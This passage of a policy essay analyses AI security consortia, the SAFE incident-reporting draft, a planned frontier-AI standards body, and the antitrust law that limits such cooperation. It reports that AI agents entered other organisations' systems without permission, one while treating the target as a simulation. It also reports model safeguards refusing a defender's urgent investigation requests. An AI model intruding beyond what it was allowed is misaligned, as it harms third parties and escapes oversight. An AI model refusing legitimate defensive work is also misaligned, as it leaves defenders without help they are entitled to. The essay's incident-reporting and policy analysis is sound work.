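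A second closed provider helps only if the two tend to fail at different times. Suppose each of two providers refuses 5% of a defender's urgent requests. If the refusals are independent, both will refuse the same request 1 time in 400. If both providers' safeguards are triggered by the same attack commands, they may refuse together as often as 1 time in 20, in which case the second provider adds nothing. A model on the defender's own computers can also fail, but for other reasons, so it may be a better backup than a second closed model even if it is less capable.

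Closed developers can approve defenders in advance, which should prevent many refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber after the attack. But the provider or a government can still end that access, and the defender still has to send sensitive data to another company.

The main objection, which Amodei also raises, is that attackers can download the same tools and run them without effective safeguards. The Linux Foundation concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models but replies that attackers can also steal or misuse closed ones.

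A closed model carried out the Hugging Face attack, so keeping weights closed doesn't prevent all harm. But its developer still held the model, and its safeguards had been deliberately reduced, so the incident is weak evidence of what criminals would do if they could download an equally capable model.

Much depends on how quickly defenders can use what they learn. In software, defenders can search their own code with the same model attackers have, although maintainers are already struggling to patch the vulnerabilities AI finds. Amodei is more worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense would take years.

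The incident is also a strong reason to keep existing open-weight models available to defenders, but a much weaker one for releasing the weights of the best hacking models. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs without refusing, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. The incident therefore gives less support to Nvidia's broader claim that defenders should have open *frontier* tools. A ban on the use of Chinese models by American companies would have kept Hugging Face, but not attackers, from using GLM-5.2. Amodei opposes such bans for a similar reason, so Anthropic and the alliance agree on this point.

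### What the alliance has released

Members have contributed many tools. Nvidia released NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behavior easier to test and trace. Mistral released the weights of Shieldstral, a model that detects unsafe content. Cisco released two small models that help locate known vulnerabilities in code. Uber published parts of a system it uses to monitor more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

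The alliance may have caused little of this, since some of the tools predate it. Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates simulated attacks on AI systems, dates from 2024, and Amazon's Cedar, a language for setting limits on what agents may do, dates from 2023. Some of the other items are not tools that outsiders can use. For example, CrowdStrike reported 96% accuracy in internal tests for an Nvidia model it was adapting to write search queries for security investigations, but the announcement did not promise to release the adapted model.

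The list also contains a lot of overlap. Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa each contributed their own software for directing AI agents to find vulnerabilities, and Microsoft and Wiz have similar systems. Publishing these tools at least lets other defenders choose among them. The alliance does not appear to have published how many flaws people have found or fixed with the shared tools.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lose little by staying outside, because they can download the open tools too.

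The most important joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members published a draft on August 4. Participants would have to report any case in which an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, even if the model had treated the target as a simulation. They would also report certain near misses and preserve records of what the agent did, and SAFE would look for recurring failures.

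Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines. OpenAI voluntarily did much of what the companies propose after the attack on Hugging Face.

| What SAFE would require | What happened after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Tell the affected organization as soon as possible | The two companies' teams made contact after Hugging Face had begun containing the attack |
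| Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days | SAFE did not exist |
| Publish a preliminary report within 30 days, when appropriate | OpenAI published one five days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Report on repairs within 90 days | OpenAI published updates within eight days of its first report |

By itself, OpenAI could not compare its incident with those of other developers. Such a comparison could lead to shared testing rules, such as blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default or stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the process should apply equally to open and closed systems, and that no single vendor should control the findings.

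SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to NASA. But SAFE offers companies no legal protection, so a developer that reports a break-in could be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he was speaking mainly for companies that had already chosen to join. The alliance's website still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

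### What the absences changed

The absence of these developers matters most for SAFE. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic confirmed similar breaches by its own models. Meta became the third major developer to disclose one, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. None of the three belongs to the alliance, and without them SAFE would lack the records of the incidents that prompted it. The draft invites model developers in general, so the three could perhaps take part in SAFE without joining the alliance or endorsing its views on open weights.

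The alliance also can't fix the problem that Hugging Face ran into, because only the developers of closed models can change safeguards that treat an investigator as an attacker. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined, the alliance could have worked on a common way to verify defenders, so that a company under attack would not have to apply to each developer separately.

The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matters less for finding software flaws, because members such as Cisco and CrowdStrike already use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models through those developers' own programs, and the alliance's tools can direct both closed and open models.

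Anthropic's absence made it easier for the alliance to ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets", because it didn't have to negotiate the wording with a company that wanted to leave the question to safety tests. OpenAI's and Google's absence probably mattered less for this, since both had signed the letter.

The members may also have found it easier to write strict reporting rules without the developers whose models had broken into other companies' systems. They published the SAFE draft only eight days after the launch. But Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI also develop models, and nobody knows whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have objected. Strict rules will achieve little if the developers that had the incidents don't agree to follow them.

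## A standards body run by three developers, and the limits set by competition law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not joined the alliance that drafted the SAFE reporting rules, but by September 2026 they were planning to write their own safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. A developer outside this body might have to follow rules that its competitors wrote, whereas one outside Glasswing could still search its own code.

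### What the three developers are planning

The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were discussing it before September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

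The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties and its refusals to admit a firm.

The three developers at first wanted federal oversight too. Drawing on The Information's reporting, 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

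According to 李, the body would:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors
- decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation

The working group has not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to do enough. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the group also has not said what the body could do to a developer that breaks the rules. Without penalties, the body would resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than FINRA.

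The group has discussed well-known outsiders for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, advises CAISI but sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which could make other developers doubt the body's independence. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

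The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. The White House has reached a separate, voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports two deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will probably choose their auditors before the body meant to certify auditors exists.

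### What other companies have said

Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator, but Meta and Nvidia signed the accord and so promised to hire auditors. The companies may prefer auditors they choose themselves to ones that a regulator or competitor has approved. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, also signed, but its promise to the White House is weak evidence of whether SpaceXAI would accept standards from three of its rivals.

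Microsoft, a fellow founder of the Frontier Model Forum, is not among the reported planners of the new body and did not sign the accord. In October, its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" standards and outlined industry-wide proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The harshest criticism came from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer. He wrote in an essay that the leading companies wanted to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else, and called the result "a cartel by another name" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Cohere competes with the companies he criticized, but it is also the kind of company that would have to follow their rules.

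李 reports that the body is not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it could evaluate them later if their models became capable enough. These developers would avoid compliance costs at first, but they might be absent while the founders write the rules. The working group has not decided who can be a member, and some in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

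### Why it matters who writes the rules

If a company is left off a warning list, its competitors can still give it the information by sending the warning later or publishing it. Publishing a standard may not solve an outsider's problem, because the problem may be the requirements themselves. If customers, insurers or governments insist on certification, a developer that can't meet the standard can't sell to them, however good its security is.

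If the body required a $5 million audit of every major model, the audit would cost a developer with 500 million users one cent per user and a startup with 500,000 users $10 per user. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy of raising rivals' costs, showing that a company can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. The three developers' willingness to pay for audits therefore does not prove good faith.

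Some developers could be unable to meet a standard however much they spent. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for OpenAI to follow and impossible for a company that publishes its weights. The rule could still be reasonable, since someone worried about biological weapons might favor it without any interest in OpenAI's profits. But when only closed-model developers write it, outsiders have no good way to tell whether they chose it for safety or commercial reasons. It would help if they had to explain why a less restrictive rule, such as stricter testing before release, would not be enough.

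Leaving developers out can also make the rules worse for security. A group of only closed-model developers might not have anticipated the problem Hugging Face had in July, when safeguards blocked its investigation. Developers that had no say in the rules may also refuse to follow them, and attackers can then use their models instead.

The case for letting the three go first is that they have the most experience with the most capable models, and three companies can agree faster than 30. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) takes a middle position. It supports the proposal Hassabis made in June to the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Its example is the Basel Committee's capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforce.

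### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing among competitors, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A business or customer harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

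Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company acting alone may normally refuse to deal with anyone. Anthropic would not break Section 1 by deciding on its own not to give OpenAI a model, but if Anthropic and Google agreed that neither would deal with OpenAI, they would form a group boycott, which may be illegal. Section 2 of the act restricts single companies only if they have a monopoly or are close to getting one, and the Supreme Court has rarely required even a monopolist to help a rival.

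Three Supreme Court cases show how this applies to organizations that competitors run together.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the rules of the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, were illegal. Members could not pass AP's news to outsiders. A newspaper that competed with no member could join fairly easily. If a competing member objected, however, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of what AP had collected since 1900 from the members it would compete with. The Chicago Sun, a rival of the Chicago Tribune, failed to get in. The majority rejected AP's argument that newspapers could get news from other agencies. AP could still turn applicants away, but it could no longer consider whether they would compete with a member.

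In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its share of the profits. It claimed that the expulsion was a *per se* illegal boycott. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a cooperative needs membership rules to work well. It held that a court should assume an expulsion is harmful only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies.

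*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a model electrical code that a private fire-safety association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic pipes for wiring, and an expert panel agreed. Makers of steel pipes, led by Allied Tube, then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, and Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defense 7 to 2 because the association was not a legislature and its members had a financial interest in the result. A jury had already awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the tripling of damages under antitrust law. The Court accepted that private standards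 can be useful, but only if the process keeps companies from using them to shut out competing products.

Allied Tube is the closest of the three to the planned AI body. The steel makers also had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. Ten years earlier, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Court rejected a broader safety defense. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, so it forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The Court held that a profession can't suspend price competition on the grounds that competition itself is unsafe. This does not rule out safety standards, but an AI company would not succeed in defending an agreement just by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous.

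### Singh's case against Glasswing

In the *ProMarket* article that noted OpenAI's absence, Singh argued that Project Glasswing risks breaking Section 1 in several ways. Members might be jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which could be illegal *per se*. They were also privately sharing technical data and working methods, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. Their best practices could become industry standards that keep others out. Small security companies that compete with CrowdStrike, a member, could be among those harmed.

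The boycott argument depends on who decides which companies to exclude. Singh refers to a "collective decision to exclude" outsiders, but the article gives no evidence of one. Anthropic alone appears to have chosen the partners. Its contracts with them are agreements, so Section 1 applies to their terms, but agreeing to supply CrowdStrike does not mean agreeing with it to refuse its competitors. AP's members could help keep their own rivals out, but no public evidence suggests that Glasswing's partners could. The boycott argument would be much stronger if, for example, Google had asked Anthropic to keep OpenAI out and Anthropic had agreed.

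The confidentiality that the partners had asked for in the first five weeks came closest to a joint restriction. They had a good security reason to keep quiet about unpatched flaws, but it would not have justified a partner hiding a flaw from a competitor once disclosure was no longer dangerous.

A monopoly claim against Anthropic alone would also be difficult. OpenAI had a comparable model within 11 weeks at most, and small security companies could apply to its program. It would therefore be hard to show, under the test in the stationery case, that nobody could compete without Mythos. The AP ruling is a reason for some caution, because AP lost even though other news agencies existed. But the case against AP was based on an agreement among competitors, and there seems to be no such agreement here.

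Singh also doubts the security justification, comparing it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 as too dangerous. OpenAI later released the model, and the large-scale harm it had feared did not follow. The comparison is much less convincing now. Maintainers have patched more than 600 flaws found in Anthropic's open-source scan, so Mythos plainly had a serious security use, even if Anthropic also had commercial reasons for restricting it.

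The argument about information is harder to dismiss. Glasswing's partners include close competitors in cloud computing and in security software, and meeting for a good purpose would not excuse them legally if they used the meetings to coordinate their businesses. There is no public evidence that they did so, either. Singh reasonably concludes that the government should examine the arrangement, without claiming that a court would certainly find it illegal.

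### The legal risk of letting competitors in

A consortium cannot avoid antitrust law by admitting everyone, because open admission brings more competitors together. In United States v. Container Corporation of America (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had given each other their latest prices on request. The companies had not agreed to charge a particular price, but exchanging prices was enough to violate antitrust law in that market because it tended to keep prices from falling.

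AI developers could easily pass on commercially sensitive information while discussing safety. Suppose OpenAI tells Google that its next model has failed a biological-risk test and will need two more months of work. Google's safety team may need to know about the failed test. But Google would also learn that it has two months before a competing launch, so it could delay its own product or keep its prices up. OpenAI could share the test and the dangerous behavior while leaving out the model's name and release date. The Frontier Model Forum limits what its members may share, partly to keep such details out.

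Agreeing on what to do with the information is riskier than sharing it. In a 1925 case, the Supreme Court found that cement makers had acted lawfully when they exchanged information to catch customers who were ordering more cement than they needed under fixed-price contracts. AI developers could cite the case to defend sharing evidence of fraudulent accounts, as long as each then decided for itself whether to block a customer. A joint decision to block the customer would look more like a boycott.

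An agreement to slow down carries the greatest legal risk. Agreeing to sell less is a classic cartel practice, and some legal experts cited in Yildirim's article think a coordinated pause could violate the Sherman Act. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a lawsuit already accuses the four developers of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

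Public support for a slowdown does not prove an agreement to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors may behave alike for their own reasons. Regular private meetings are not illegal, but they make it easier to argue that similar behavior resulted from an agreement. Avoiding that suspicion is one ordinary reason for a developer's lawyers to advise against joining a consortium.

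### Protections that already exist

Sharing information about cyberattacks carries the least antitrust risk of any kind of cooperation. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They reasoned that technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program, are very different from prices or business plans. The statement describes how the agencies apply the law, but it does not change the law or prevent private lawsuits.

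Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law if they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help each other prevent or investigate threats. Threat indicators include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls. The exemption clearly covers much of what Akrites does and arguably the sharing of some jailbreaks, but probably not a warning that a model can help make a toxin. The act does not allow boycotts, price fixing or exchanges of plans for future competition.

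This exemption lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November. Congress later extended it through September 30, 2026, but it is unclear whether it has been renewed since. If it has lapsed, ordinary bug sharing remains legal, but companies have lost a strong defense against lawsuits over it.

A consortium can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In October 2014 the department told the security company CyberPoint that it had no plans to challenge TruSTAR, a platform where companies could share incident reports anonymously. Singh recommends this route for Glasswing, and points out that the department issued several letters to medical suppliers working together during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the time, the agencies aimed to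 answer within a week. But a letter covers only the conduct the companies described, private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department can change its mind. In 2020 it revised a letter it had given the engineering association IEEE five years earlier.

For joint projects in general, competitors used to rely on guidelines that the agencies published in 2000. These included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidance, asking specifically about new technologies and data sharing. That November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still wanted guidance or review letters for AI safety work.

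Few of those experts wanted a new exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that letting the agencies trade competition for safety would lead to more exceptions for whatever goal was politically popular. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

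The AI companies have disagreed about this. Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety cooperation or at least enable it, perhaps with waivers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that no waiver was needed and compared the talks to airlines sharing safety information. They may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation, since sharing test results needs much less legal protection than agreeing to slow down.

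In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation among AI developers on security threats from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to add an exemption to defense legislation. The administration has been skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation could keep new competitors out and an exemption could stop existing ones from competing. In October the administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

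Ferguson's objection applies much more strongly to a broad exemption for a slowdown than to a narrow one for exchanging warnings, because a warning that helps a competitor block an attack does not protect anyone from competition. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the auditing deadlines, so he evidently accepts some coordinated safety commitments when the government arranges them.

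### The European rules

European Union law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but permits some that bring technical or economic progress, share the benefits with consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. It can apply to American companies whose agreements affect European markets.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are more specific about standards than current American guidance. A standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions can still be legal, but the companies have to justify its effects. A body of three developers that decided alone which competitors' models had to be tested would need a strong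 justification.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, could not require rival competitions to get their approval unless they used transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Both bodies organize competitions themselves, so they had a conflict of interest. The planned AI body would have the same conflict if three developers controlled it and customers would not buy a model without its approval.

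### How the law would apply to the planned body

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners alone, which weakens the boycott case against Glasswing. The new body could not rely on that point, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be deciding together. Setting up a separate organization would not change that. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that American football teams could not escape Section 1 by licensing their logos through a company they owned together, because the teams remained competitors with separate interests.

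The three developers started writing standards together partly because the White House told them to agree first, but that encouragement would not protect them either. In 1940 the Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices. The companies argued that government officials had known about the program and approved of it, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

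FINRA is in a safer position because Congress gave the SEC power over it. Such oversight mattered in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and wire lines to a Dallas dealer, Harold Silver, and would not tell him why. The Court held the exchange liable, noting that the SEC had no power to review the order and that Silver had no chance to answer the accusations. A private AI body that refused to certify a developer or auditor without giving reasons would be in much the same position as the exchange.

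The planned activities differ a lot in how much risk they carry.

| Activity | Main legal risk | Best available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of software flaws | Members also discuss prices or plans | The 2014 statement, and the 2015 act if it is in force |
| Sharing incidents and dangerous capabilities | Reports reveal when a rival will release a model | Leaving out product details, and a business review letter |
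| Setting tests and certifying auditors | Founders shut out competitors or their auditors | Open procedures, published criteria and appeals |
| Agreeing to delay new models | A court treats it as a cartel limiting output | A new law or a government order that binds each company separately |

Congress has also encouraged well-run standards organizations. Under a 2004 law, an organization that notifies the agencies of its standards work can limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages, and courts must judge that work under the rule of reason. To qualify, it needs open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a way to appeal. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still face triple damages for misusing the organization.

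Congress may eventually establish government supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, two of which rely on independent organizations to check models. If one of those two passed, a private body that already certified auditors could gain a large influence over which organizations did the checking. Who had written its criteria would then matter even more, although a regulator could reject them.

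Admitting more developers would reduce the legal risk, but it would not by itself stop the founders from controlling the result. If the three founders added Meta and Cohere and decided by simple majority, they could still outvote the newcomers three to two. Requiring four votes out of five would force them to persuade at least one newcomer. Unrestricted membership can also help an incumbent, since Allied Tube's recruits joined an association that was open to them. A safer design would give separate votes to closed-model developers, open-weight developers, customers and independent experts, with no group holding a majority. FINRA's bylaws already require more public members than industry members on its board, and the three developers could copy that rule without waiting for the government.
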